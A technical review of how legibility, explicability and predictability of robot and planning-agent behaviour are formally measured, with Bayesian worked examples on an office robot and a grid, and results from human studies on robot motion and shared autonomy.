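# Explicability and Legibility of AI Agents: Formal Measures of What an Observer Can Infer from Behaviour

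## The agent, the observer and the observer's model of the agent

Legibility, explicability and predictability measure how much a person can work out about an artificial agent by watching it. They come from robotics and from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal. Researchers devised them for machines that work with people or share a space with them. Each measure gives the agent's behaviour a numerical score, and a planner can then search for behaviour that scores high, or low if the agent needs to conceal something.

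*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) gives the example of a robot assistant crossing an office on a coffee run while the floor manager watches. From experience, she believes the robot is on either a coffee run or a mail run, but she knows it may be on an errand she hasn't thought of. Legibility measures how strongly the robot's movements point her to its true errand. Explicability measures how well its movements fit what she expected, which matters if she wonders whether it is working properly. Predictability measures how well she can foresee the rest of its route, which she needs to do to step into the corridor without a collision. A robot can score well on one measure and poorly on another. If the shortest routes to the coffee machine and the mail room share a corridor, a robot moving along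 that corridor does what she expects but doesn't show her which errand it is on.

These measures concern behaviour seen from outside. Planning researchers call them "interpretability" measures, but that word more often refers to the study of what happens inside a neural network, and the manager never looks inside the robot. The measures also have nothing to do with the readability of text, although Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain legibility by comparing it to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when somebody else has to read the result, but fall back on habit in a diary. A legible robot likewise puts extra effort into its movements for the sake of whoever is watching.

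### Two models of one robot

The *agent's model* consists of the goal, costs, abilities and starting state that produce the robot's behaviour. The manager sees none of these. Her *observer's model* is what she believes the agent's model to be. It often consists of several hypotheses, each with a probability.

The agent and the observer's model of it can differ in many ways. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) lists the agent's beliefs about the world, its goals, its capabilities and its reward function. It also includes the observer's computing power, since she may not be able to find the best plan in her head. In one example, a robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit a wall on the direct route, so a longer route may suit it better. An observer who hasn't thought about the arm sees the detour as pointless.

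A score for how that detour looks has to be computed in the observer's model. The robot's own model would rate the detour as flawless, which is correct but doesn't help the person watching. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) specifies that the relevant model is the observer's model of the robot, not the one she would use to run the errand herself. A manager who takes the stairs knows that a wheeled robot cannot, so she won't find it odd when the robot heads for the lift.

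The robot can only estimate that model. It reasons that "the observer thinks that my goal is coffee", which psychologists call a second-order theory of mind. If the estimate is wrong, the robot can choose a route that scores as highly legible but confuses the manager. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid further nesting by assuming that the manager does not expect the robot to model her. If she did, she might excuse a strange swerve as a signal meant for her, and the robot would have to account for that too.

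The estimate can be better for some tasks than for others. Chakraborti and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people expect an agent moving through space to take short paths. People's expectations vary a great deal for errands with many steps, and some researchers have tried to learn them from human feedback on the agent's behaviour. It is unclear how closely expectations learned from a crowd match those of one particular manager.

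### From behaviour to belief

A *trace* is the sequence of states and actions from the robot's first move to its last. The *prefix* is the part the manager has seen so far, and the *completion* is the part still to come. One prefix usually has many possible completions. Every trace also has a *cost*, which may be its length, the time or energy it takes, or whatever else the agent is assumed to be trying to keep low. The cost depends on the model, so the same trace can have a low cost in the robot's model and a high cost in the manager's.

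Suppose the robot reaches a fork and turns left. Suppose also that, as the manager sees it, a robot on a coffee run would turn left with probability 0.88 and a robot on a mail run with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule converts these figures into a belief about the errand:

P(goal | prefix) = P(prefix | goal) × P(goal) / Σ P(prefix | g) × P(g), where the sum is over every goal g the observer considers.

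If she thought the two errands equally likely beforehand, her probability for coffee is now (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5), or about 0.77. Her starting probabilities, or *priors*, matter as much as the turn. If the robot carries mail three times as often as coffee, the same left turn raises her probability for coffee only from 0.25 to 0.52.

The rule divides belief only among the hypotheses on the list. If the robot does something bizarre that has a probability of 0.001 on a coffee run and 0.0001 on a mail run, a manager with equal priors would be 91% sure it was on a coffee run, whereas a real manager would suspect a fault. Sreedharan and colleagues propose fixing this by adding a "none of the above" hypothesis, which is important later in this report.

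The figures 0.88 and 0.27 have to come from somewhere, and in most of this literature they come from the *noisy-rational model*, the assumption that an agent takes costlier behaviour with exponentially lower probability:

P(trace | model) ∝ exp(−β × cost).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each trace by its total over all traces possible in the model makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all traces that begin with it. The *rationality parameter* β sets how sharply probability falls as cost rises.

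Give the robot two routes for each errand. Coffee costs 4 if it turns left at the fork and 6 if it goes straight on; mail costs 5 by the left turn and 4 straight on. With β = 1, the left turn has probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88 on a coffee run and e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁴) = 0.27 on a mail run. Other values of β give other beliefs, again from equal priors:

| β | P(left turn \| coffee) | P(left turn \| mail) | P(coffee \| left turn) |
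|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| → ∞ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At β = 0, cost has no effect and every trace is equally likely. The manager assumes the robot acts at random, so in this example the turn tells her nothing about its goal. As β grows towards infinity, all the probability gathers on the lowest-cost trace, or is shared equally if several tie, and one turn is then enough to identify the goal. With infinite β, however, a single wasted step on the way to either goal makes both likelihoods zero, and Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero. Dragan and Srinivasa make the point informally, noting that an observer who expects the lowest-cost path is unlikely to be completely surprised by a slightly different one.

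Only differences in cost within a model matter. If the mail room were ten units further down the building, both mail routes would cost ten units more, the common factor would cancel, and the table would not change. Other choices are possible. Persiani and Hellström also use an exponential, but they apply it to the cost of the best plan divided by the cost of the best plan that contains the observed actions. With this ratio, one wasted step counts for more in a five-step errand than in a fifty-step errand.

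In these measures, β belongs to the observer's model of the agent, so it may be low even when the agent plans perfectly. Sreedharan and colleagues use it to represent both how good a planner the observer takes the agent to be and how well the observer can tell apart routes of similar cost.

### Where this picture of the observer comes from

Whether people reason in this way is an empirical question, and much of the evidence that they do, at least roughly, comes from developmental psychology. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment with one-year-olds, which Gergely later described to roboticists in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* The infants repeatedly watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The obstacle was then removed. In one test film the small circle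 made the same jump over empty space, and in another it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, which usually indicates surprise in such studies, even though they had already seen that movement many times. A control group had first seen the same jumps with the obstacle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, and these infants looked equally long at both films. They had never seen the circle move efficiently, so they had no reason to expect it to do so in the test.

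Gergely and the psychologist Gergely Csibra explain the result by the *principle of rational action*, under which observers assume that an action serves a goal and pursues it by the most efficient means available in the situation. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), they call the one-year-olds' outlook a "teleological stance", which relates an action, a goal and the physical constraints without attributing beliefs or desires to the circle.

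An observer needs some such principle because the same behaviour can fit many goals. A friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup down or measure the water. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, call this an inverse problem, one in which the data fit too many answers until the observer adds an assumption. They compare it to vision, which resolves ambiguous shading by assuming that light falls from above. To infer goals, observers assume that the actor is efficient. Like the assumption about light, this can be false, and it misleads an observer who doesn't know the actor's constraints, as happened with the robot's arm. Csibra and Gergely also distinguish inference from action to goal (she is grinding beans, so there will be coffee) from inference from goal to action (she wants coffee, so she will fetch water). Dragan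 and Srinivasa built their robot measures on that distinction. As evidence that the efficiency assumption extends to machines, Csibra and Gergely cite experiments in which infants applied it to robots.

A measure of efficiency should account for danger as well as path length. Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Ground*, showed 12- to 15-month-olds an animated agent that jumped over trenches of different depths. The jumps were physically identical and always succeeded, yet the infants expected the agent to avoid the deeper trenches. A related line of evidence is disputed. An earlier study had found that 14-month-olds copy an odd action only if the adult chose it freely, a result first explained by the principle of rational action. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, varied how eye-catching the surroundings were, found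 the opposite pattern, and concluded that distraction is a better explanation. This dispute concerns imitation and does not affect the findings on jumping agents.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, expressed the principle in the mathematics above. *Inverse planning* uses Bayes' rule to infer a goal from actions, reversing a planner, which works from a goal to actions. Their β governs each action rather than the whole trace, but it plays the same role. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a maze with three marked destinations, A, B and C, and at various pauses rated how likely each was to be its goal. Some mazes had a solid wall, and others had a gap in the wall that offered a short cut to B. When the dot went round a solid wall, people rated A and B about equally likely. When it took the same path past an open gap, they rated B less likely,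 since a dot bound for B would have gone through. The noisy-rational model captures this inference because it compares each trace with the alternatives, so what the agent could have done but didn't counts as evidence.

The fit was good, but not for every version of the model. The version that allowed the dot to change its goal midway correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. The version with a single fixed goal reached only 0.82, below the 0.96 of a crude rule based only on the latest move. When people judged in retrospect what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment, the fixed-goal version's correlation fell to 0.57. The office calculation also assumes a single fixed goal. However, the experimenters had deliberately included twisting paths to separate the models, and in the first experiment all the models made similar predictions on most trials. The crude rule also failed where the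 last step was ambiguous and only the earlier path revealed the goal. The fixed-goal version fitted best with β at 0.5, against 2.0 for the goal-changing version, because it can explain a change of goal only as noise. A value of β fitted to people's judgments therefore depends on what else the model leaves out.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) moves from mazes to bodies acting on objects. It applies the same exponential rule to whole plans for stacking blocks and crossing obstacle courses, with kinetic energy as the cost. The model's answers were close to people's judgments, and it still outperformed rival models when other cost functions were used. However, a version that included hands and reach but not gravity matched people's judgments less well. Some of the plans that use the least energy involve pulling out one block so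 that the rest drop into place, and an observer whose model lacks gravity would not understand their purpose.

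## Legibility: how quickly behaviour reveals the true goal

A person and a robot are clearing a table. The robot's arm reaches towards two bottles that stand side by side, and the person wants to know which one it will take so that she can reach for the other. If the arm goes straight for its target, most of its path is also consistent with reaching for the other bottle, so she can't tell which it is until late in the movement. She can tell early on if the arm swings out to the side first. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) turned this difference into a measure in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give the full derivation. They call motion legible if an observer can infer the correct goal from it "quickly and confidently".

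Roboticists had previously tried to make a robot's goal apparent quickly by having the robot imitate people, keeping its arm where the person could see it, or programming in techniques borrowed from animators. The new measure is defined directly in terms of the observer's belief about the goal.

### From a partial path to a belief

Let S be the robot's starting position, Q the position it has reached, and G one of its possible goals. The observer has seen the prefix from S to Q. Bayes' rule gives her belief:

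P(G | prefix) ∝ P(prefix | G) × P(G).

The prior P(G) can reflect what the observer thinks the robot can do, since she won't expect it to go for an object she thinks it can't lift.

That leaves P(prefix | G), the probability that a robot heading for G would start out like this. Dragan and Srinivasa consider every trajectory from S to G and ask what share of the total probability belongs to those that begin with the prefix:

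P(prefix | G) = ∫ P(prefix, then completion) / ∫ P(trajectory).

The integral in the numerator covers all completions from Q to G, and the one in the denominator covers all trajectories from S to G. The formula uses integrals rather than sums because an arm moving through space can take infinitely many paths.

Next comes an assumption: the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its parts. This allows the prefix to move outside the upper integral. The noisy-rational model, with β = 1, then supplies the probabilities. With C for cost,

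P(prefix | G) ∝ exp(−C(prefix)) × ∫ exp(−C(completion)) / ∫ exp(−C(trajectory)).

The two remaining integrals are hard to compute, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate them with *Laplace's approximation*. Because exp(−C) is largest for the lowest-cost path and falls quickly around it, most of the integral comes from paths close to that one. If the cost rises quadratically as a path departs from the lowest-cost path, the integral is exp(−cost of the lowest-cost path) multiplied by a constant that depends on how steeply the cost rises. When the cost is quadratic everywhere, this constant is the same for every goal and does not affect the final probabilities.

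Write V_G(Q) for the *cost-to-go*, the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G. The observer's belief becomes

P(G | prefix) = (1/Z) × exp(−C(prefix) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G),

where Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The numerator contains the cost of the best trip to G that includes everything the robot has done so far. The denominator contains the cost of the best trip to G from the start. Their ratio is 1 if the robot is still on a cheapest path to G, and each unit of cost wasted on the way to G divides it by e, about 2.7. The formula therefore resembles the reasoning of the infants in Gergely's experiment, who judged an action by how efficiently it led to a goal.

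This belief changes as the robot moves. To score a whole trajectory, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal, G*, over time:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | prefix up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t,

where T is the duration of the trajectory. The weight f(t) falls steadily to zero, so the first half of the movement accounts for three quarters of the score. Nothing in the theory fixes this particular weighting, and a different f moves the exaggeration to an earlier or later part of the path.

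The score is still used. Two papers on how people correct robots, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), both compute it with the weight T − t and with path length as the cost. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same weighted average, without specifying f, in work on generating robot motion while controlling how revealing it is.

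### Two routes of equal length

In a small example of the score, the robot starts at (0,0) on a grid and moves one square up, down, left or right per step, at a cost of 1 each. Its true goal is at (2,4), a rival goal is at (−2,4), and the observer thinks the two are equally likely. Each goal is six steps from the start.

Suppose the robot first steps right, to (1,0). The true goal is now five steps away and the rival seven. The robot has wasted no steps if it is heading for the true goal, but it has wasted two if it is heading for the rival, because it must undo the step it just took. The probability of the true goal is therefore 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. A second step right makes the distances four and eight, and the probability rises to 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. The probability stays at 0.98 while the robot moves up to its goal.

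Now suppose the robot goes up first. Each of the first four steps brings it one step closer to both goals, so the observer learns nothing until it turns at the top.

| Step | Weight | Right first | P(true goal) | Up first | P(true goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | (1,0) | 0.88 | (0,1) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | (2,0) | 0.98 | (0,2) | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | (2,1) | 0.98 | (0,3) | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | (2,2) | 0.98 | (0,4) | 0.50 |
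| 5 | 1 | (2,3) | 0.98 | (1,4) | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0 | (2,4) | 0.98 | (2,4) | 0.98 |

The weights add up to 15. Going right first scores (5 × 0.88 + 10 × 0.98) / 15, about 0.95. Going up first scores (14 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.88) / 15, about 0.53. Both routes take six steps, so a planner that only minimises the number of steps ranks them equally.

On this grid, the robot can be legible without taking a longer path. In open space it usually can't, because the shortest route is a single straight line and any bend away from the rival goal adds length. The scores also depend on β. If the observer expects a noisier robot, with β = 0.5, the two scores fall to 0.83 and 0.52, but their order stays the same.

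The example uses the formula as published, with each integral replaced by its best path. This is a good approximation in open space with a quadratic cost. On a large grid it is more a definition than an approximation, because the number of routes grows about fourfold with every extra step, while the probability of each route shrinks by a factor of only 2.7. The sum over all routes would be infinite unless the observer ruled out very long ones.

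For some goals, the robot can do little to make its behaviour more legible. Suppose the true goal is a third one at (0,4), between the other two. Going straight up keeps its probability at one third all the way, and a single step to either side at the start cuts it to 0.11, since that step points to one of the outer goals. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same in open space, where the most legible path to the middle one of several goals was the ordinary direct one. They also found that the closer together the goals are, the further the robot has to depart from the direct path to show which one it is heading for.

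### Why wasted effort doesn't lower the score

The formula for the observer's belief includes C(prefix), the cost the robot has already run up, which might suggest that a robot pays for wandering about. It doesn't. The prefix has the same cost whichever goal the robot is heading for, so exp(−C(prefix)) multiplies the term for every goal and cancels when Z scales them to add up to one. What remains is

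P(G | prefix) = exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) P(G) / Σ exp(V_g(S) − V_g(Q)) P(g), where the sum is over all goals g.

The observer's belief depends on the robot's path only through its start and current position. Two robots that reach the same square from the same start, one directly and the other after an hour of circling, give the observer the same belief. The probability of the prefix was already a common factor before Laplace's approximation, so the approximation doesn't cause the cancellation. The cancellation requires every hypothesis to assign the same cost to the same movement. If the observer thought a robot would save its battery on one errand but not on another, the cost of the prefix would differ between hypotheses and count as evidence.

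Suppose the robot on the grid takes its two steps to the right, then shuttles between (2,0) and (3,0) for twenty steps before climbing to the goal. An observer would probably think it had broken down, but the formula gives her 98% certainty about its goal throughout the shuttling. The legibility score rises from 0.95 to 0.97, because the trajectory now lasts 26 steps instead of six and the uncertain moment at the start makes up a smaller part of it.

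The observer in this model is a *closed-world observer*, who gives zero probability to the possibility that none of her hypotheses is right. A robot heading for either goal is very unlikely to shuttle back and forth. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and shuttling is equally unlikely under both, so seeing it doesn't change her beliefs about the goal. The same reliance on comparison left the manager in the earlier office example 91% sure of a coffee run after seeing bizarre behaviour.

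The cancellation also arises in *goal recognition*, the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its actions. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) makes use of it. The paper's example is airport surveillance, where a passenger may criss-cross the terminal to buy a newspaper and coffee before heading to a gate. Masters and Sardina proved that a system can rank the possible gates correctly from the passenger's entrance and current location alone, without tracking the route in between. This greatly reduces the computation, and the system can do most of it before the passenger arrives.

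In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, published the same year (2019), they treated the cancellation as a defect. The paper describes an agent that sets off efficiently towards one of three goals and then walks in circles, repeatedly returning to the same square. With the plain exponential formula, the probability of the favoured goal was 0.98 on every visit to that square. Two established alternatives did no better. One applies an S-shaped function to the extra cost. With this method, the probability of the favoured goal rose from 0.97 to 0.98 as the agent circled. The other divides the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan containing the observed actions. With that method, the most distant goal became more and more probable as an agent circled at its starting point.

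Masters and Sardina propose a formula in which the observer's confidence falls as the agent's behaviour becomes more wasteful, until all the goals look about equally likely. Their ranking by likelihood stays the same. This is closer to what a sensible observer would do, but she still has to divide her belief among the goals on her list. To conclude that the agent wants something else, she needs the "none of the above" hypothesis, M0.

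### Exaggeration without limit

A planner that maximises legibility can exaggerate its path without limit unless it is penalised for inefficiency. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) discovered this when they built such a planner in *Generating Legible Motion*. It starts with the most efficient trajectory, represented as a series of waypoints, and repeatedly shifts the waypoints in whatever direction raises the legibility score most. For a dot moving towards one of two goals, the planner kept bending the path further away from the other goal. Animators also exaggerate movements to make a character's intention clear, but here the exaggeration followed from the legibility formula without anyone programming it in.

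They then proved that in some cases the motion can become arbitrarily unpredictable, in the sense that its cost grows without limit. The proof uses the cost from their experiments, half the squared speed added up over the trajectory, for which the cheapest path is a straight line at constant speed. If the cheapest way to cover a distance d costs d²/2, then with equal priors the observer's belief simplifies to

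ln [P(G*) / P(rival)] = (G* − rival) · (Q − S).

The right-hand side is a dot product. It equals the distance between the two goals multiplied by how far the robot has moved in the direction from the rival goal to the true one. Every centimetre in that direction adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, so the probability of the true goal keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it. The program can therefore improve the score of any path by pushing its middle further out. The improvement reaches zero only at an infinite distance, where the path's cost is also infinite.

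The result depends on the cost function. On the grid, where cost is the number of steps, moving right past its goal's column neither raises nor lowers the robot's legibility, because no square is more than four steps closer to one goal than to the other. The formula therefore still gives no reason to stop.

Exaggeration can also bring the robot closer to things that people expect it to avoid. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the cost function penalises passing near an obstacle, so the expected path stays well clear of it. The program moved the path much closer to make clear which of the two goals the robot was heading for.

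Their remedy is to let the program consider only trajectories with cost C ≤ b. (They call the limit β, but here that letter stands for the rationality parameter.) They call the permitted set of trajectories a *trust region*, because within it they trust the model of the observer. While a trajectory costs less than b, the program improves its legibility without penalising cost. Once the cost reaches b, the program penalises further cost just enough to keep the trajectory within the limit. It can still change the shape of the path, for example by moving the bend earlier, where it has more effect on legibility.

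The cap only keeps the robot away from behaviour for which the model of the observer is inaccurate. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that it does not change the model itself. The value of b has to come from tests with people, or perhaps from how ambiguous the scene is to begin with, because it cannot be derived from the theory.

### Testing the cap with people

They expected legibility to peak at an intermediate value of b, the cap on how far the robot can depart from the direct path. With a tight cap, the robot can't depart far enough to show where it is going, and with a loose one it behaves so strangely that people get confused.

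To find it, they recruited 320 people online and used the answers of 297, after removing incomplete responses and those from people who failed an attention check. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals. There were seven versions, with b set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320, or to the lowest possible cost, which leaves only the direct path. Viewers stopped the video as soon as they felt confident, then named the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came.

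The cap had a significant effect on scores (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < 0.001) and accounted for about a fifth of their variation. Every version with b of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the direct path. The average score peaked at b = 40.

Contrary to expectation, scores at b = 320 were not significantly lower than at b = 40, and a further test put a limit on how large any fall could have been. Judged by this experiment alone, the exaggerated path did no harm but brought no further benefit.

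Dragan and Srinivasa found an odd distribution of scores under the loosest caps. Few people stopped the video in the middle. Many apparently settled on a goal as soon as the dot lurched to one side, and most of the others waited until it was arriving. Because viewers chose when to answer, the experiment hardly measured how they interpreted the motion in between.

To fill this gap, the researchers ran a second study with 90 people. They showed the whole first half of the trajectory, then asked everyone to name the goal and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Confident wrong answers counted against a trajectory. They compared the direct path with b = 40 and b = 320. Confidence differed between the three (F(2, 84) = 3.64, p = 0.03), and both confidence and the share of correct answers were highest at b = 40. The conference paper and the journal article both report a significant difference between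 40 and 320, but print p = 0.45 next to t(57) = 2.43. The 0.45 must be a misprint, since a t of that size corresponds to a p of about 0.02 before any correction for multiple comparisons.

The clearest result came from asking people how strongly they believed that the dot was heading for neither goal, a possibility the model leaves out. People who saw the b = 320 version believed this far more strongly than those who saw b = 40 (t(57) = 5.7, p < 0.001).

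The two studies give good evidence that some departure from the direct path helps people infer a goal, and that beyond a certain point, departing further doesn't help. They also show that motion with a very high cost makes people doubt that the goal is on the list at all, while a closed-world observer would be most certain of the goal from the same motion. The evidence that such motion makes people worse at naming the goal is weaker. The first study looked for this drop and did not find it, and the researchers designed the second after seeing the first study's results. The value 40 means little outside this scene, with its single dot, two goals and particular units of cost. Even in this scene, the data don't show that 40 is better than 20 or 80.

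### How well the score matches people's guesses

The trust-region studies used trajectories that the program had optimised for its own score. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, argue that this test is narrow because it reveals little about how the score rates other movements a robot might make. They designed eight robot-arm movements by hand, without using any legibility formula, and filmed the arm reaching for one of three objects. They recruited 640 people, who each watched a quarter, a half, three quarters and then all of one movement, and guessed the target each time. They then judged ten legibility scores from six papers, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, against the share of correct guesses.

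Most scores correlated only moderately with people's guesses, with rank correlations of around 0.5 in magnitude. Some were negative because those scores subtract the length of the path, and people guess better after seeing more of the path. The one clear exception was a score that uses people's guesses as an input, so computing it takes as much work as asking them.

A second set of videos, with 102 recruits, showed half of each of two simulated movements from three camera angles. The 2013 score wrongly rated the straight movement as more legible. This is a single mistake, since there were only two movements to compare. It plausibly arose because people's guesses changed with the camera angle, while the formula uses positions in space and ignores where the observer stands. Wallkotter and colleagues also used every score with its published settings, and tuning might have improved some of them.

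Another problem is deciding what should count as a goal. Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor cares more about whether it will pass on her left or her right than about which end of the corridor it is heading for. If the goals are defined as the two ends, which is the obvious choice, the direct path is already as legible as it can be, since a robot heading for one end has no reason to move towards the other.

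In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested two ways of defining a robot's intention, as a destination or as a passing side, with 45 people who walked up and down a hallway while a robot came the other way. In both cases the robot's controller gave weight to the probability that the walker would assign to the robot's true intention, computed with an exponential formula like the one above. People moved more smoothly, thought the robot more competent and found the encounter less demanding when the intention was a passing side than when it was a destination. The advantage was greatest when the robot could revise its choice of side as the person moved.

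A second study, also with 45 people, added a distraction. Goyal and colleagues model inattention with a parameter that works like a low β. The more distracted the walker is, the more evenly her belief spreads over the possibilities. Legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not always reflect this benefit. These participants had to act on their inferences while the robot was still moving, unlike the people in the video studies.

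### Scoring one action at a time

The 2013 score applies to a complete trajectory, so the planner has to know the whole path in advance. This is impossible if a person is steering at the same time. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a score for single actions, which is quick enough for a robot to compute many times a second.

One application is robot arms that help people with motor impairments. The user pushes a joystick, and the robot infers which object she wants and blends its movement with hers. She can't see what it has inferred. If a cup and a box of tissues lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest path to one looks like the shortest path to the other. She doesn't know whether she can let go of the joystick, so she keeps steering even when the robot has inferred the right object.

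Write θ for a possible goal, s for the current state and a for an action. The robot has a model π(a | s, θ) of how likely a user who wants θ would be to take action a. It is a noisy-rational model for single actions, in which an action is more likely the closer it brings the arm to θ and the less effort it takes. The robot already uses this model to infer the user's goal from her joystick movements. The legibility score applies the same model to the robot's own actions:

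The legibility of an action a in state s is L(a) = log π(a | s, θ*) − log max π(a | s, θ), where π(a | s, θ) is the probability that an agent with goal θ takes action a in state s, θ* is the agent's true goal, and the maximum is over all goals θ other than θ*.

This score is the logarithm of the ratio of the action's likelihood under θ*, the goal that the robot has inferred, to its likelihood under whichever other goal explains it best. A score of zero means that the action fits both goals equally well, and a negative score means that it fits the other goal better.

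With two goals, L is exactly the amount one action adds to the observer's log odds. On the grid, with β = 1 and progress measured in steps, the first step to the right has L = 2, which multiplies the odds by e² and raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, as before. A first step upwards has L = 0.

Wasted effort cancels out of this measure too. At (2,0), the step up towards the robot's goal has L = 0.48, but so do the steps right and down, which take it away from both goals. Liu and colleagues prevent such detours in another way. Their robot considers only directions within a cone around the direct one, and chooses the action with the highest w × L(a) + Q(a), where Q is higher the closer the action brings the arm to the inferred goal, and w sets how much legibility counts.

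Twenty people used the method in a simulation to steer a dot towards one of two targets close together. Halfway through, the simulation paused and they reported whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. Without legibility (w = 0), people said the robot had understood them in 38% of trials and named the inferred target correctly in 54%, about chance. Both figures were 96% with w = 5 and 99% with w = 10. People also put less effort into the joystick with legibility.

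People found the robot's behaviour more intuitive at w = 10, the strongest setting, than at w = 5, with average ratings of 8.35 and 6.70 out of 10. But they rated the collaboration about equally, at 6.95 for w = 10 and 7.00 for w = 5, and some found the robot too assertive at w = 10.

Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes, 8 cm apart. Compared with ordinary assistance, legible assistance reduced their effort by 27% and raised the rating for intuitiveness from 5.1 to 8.3. It also took longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, because the arm no longer followed the shortest path. For safety reasons, the researchers did not stop the arm halfway to ask questions, so the only direct evidence that people could tell what the robot had inferred comes from the simulation.

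In the 2013 score, G* is the robot's actual goal. Here, θ* is only the robot's best guess at what its user wants. If the guess is wrong, a high score means that the robot is clearly heading for the wrong object. This could help the user notice the mistake early and correct it. But the robot also takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the object, so a confident mistake could be harder to overrule. Liu and colleagues raise this risk but did not test it.

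## Predictability: foreseeing what the agent will do

A person who already knows a robot's goal may still need to know how the robot will reach it. She may want to picture an arm's path to a bottle so that she can keep her own hand clear, or to know which object a robot clearing a table will pick up next. Researchers use "predictability" for both cases, and Chakraborti and colleagues group work on both under that heading, but the measures differ. *Expectation match* scores how closely a trajectory resembles what an observer expects given a known goal. *Predictability* in the narrower sense is the probability that an observer who has seen a prefix of the agent's behaviour gives to the way the agent actually completes it.

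### Matching what the observer expects

Expectation match is the older measure. Dragan and colleagues introduced it together with legibility in 2013, because roboticists had often assumed that a robot that moves as people expect also makes its goal clear. In their model, the observer knows the goal and imagines the trajectory with the lowest cost C. The robot's real trajectory then scores

expectation match = exp(−C(trajectory)).

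Dragan (2015), in the doctoral thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, derives the exponential from an assumption about the observer's expectations. Suppose the observer expects the robot's trajectory to have some average cost K. Many probability distributions over trajectories have that average. The *principle of maximum entropy* selects the most spread-out one, which adds no further assumptions and is proportional to exp(−λC). The number λ depends on K and plays the same role as β in the noisy-rational model. Dragan absorbs it into the cost.

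The score lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't a probability because it isn't divided by the total over all trajectories. It is useful for ranking trajectories to the same goal but misleading for comparing trajectories to different goals. With a cost of 1 per step, a direct walk of six steps scores e⁻⁶ and a direct walk of two steps scores e⁻², although neither would surprise an observer. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes scoring trajectories by their average log-likelihood per step under a model of human expectations, which makes the score depend less on length.

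Expectation match relies on predicting motion from a known goal, while legibility relies on inferring the goal from motion, so the two can favour different paths. Suppose an arm starts at (0,0) and takes one unit of time to reach its goal at (1,2), with a rival goal at (−1,2). The cost is again half the squared speed, added up over time. The straight path has a cost of 2.5. Halfway along it, an observer who knows when the arm will arrive, but not where, gives the true goal a probability of 0.88. A path that bends through (1,1) at the halfway point raises that probability to 0.98, but it has a cost of 3 and lowers the expectation match from 0.082 to 0.050. Without a rival goal nearby, the straight path would be clear enough and the bend would be unnecessary.

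### A dot, a robot and a human arm

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether real observers notice this conflict. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a reach towards one of two objects standing close together. The performer was a moving dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out so that viewers couldn't see the eyes. Each performer made one direct movement, which had the higher expectation match, and one exaggerated movement, which had the higher legibility score. HERB's direct movement had computed scores of 0.54 for expectation match and 0.63 for legibility, while its exaggerated movement had scores of 0.42 and 0.67, so the two movements were fairly close.

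Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched both movements, and rated how well each matched that path on a scale from 1 to 7. The direct movement scored 0.8 points higher on average (F(1, 310) = 21.88, p < 0.001). Other participants had to guess the goal and received the same kind of score for speed and accuracy as in the first trust-region study. They averaged 6.75 with the exaggerated movement and 5.73 with the direct one (p = 0.019). Guessing at random moments would have scored 2.5. Both differences were in the direction the theory predicted, but the choice of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in each score.

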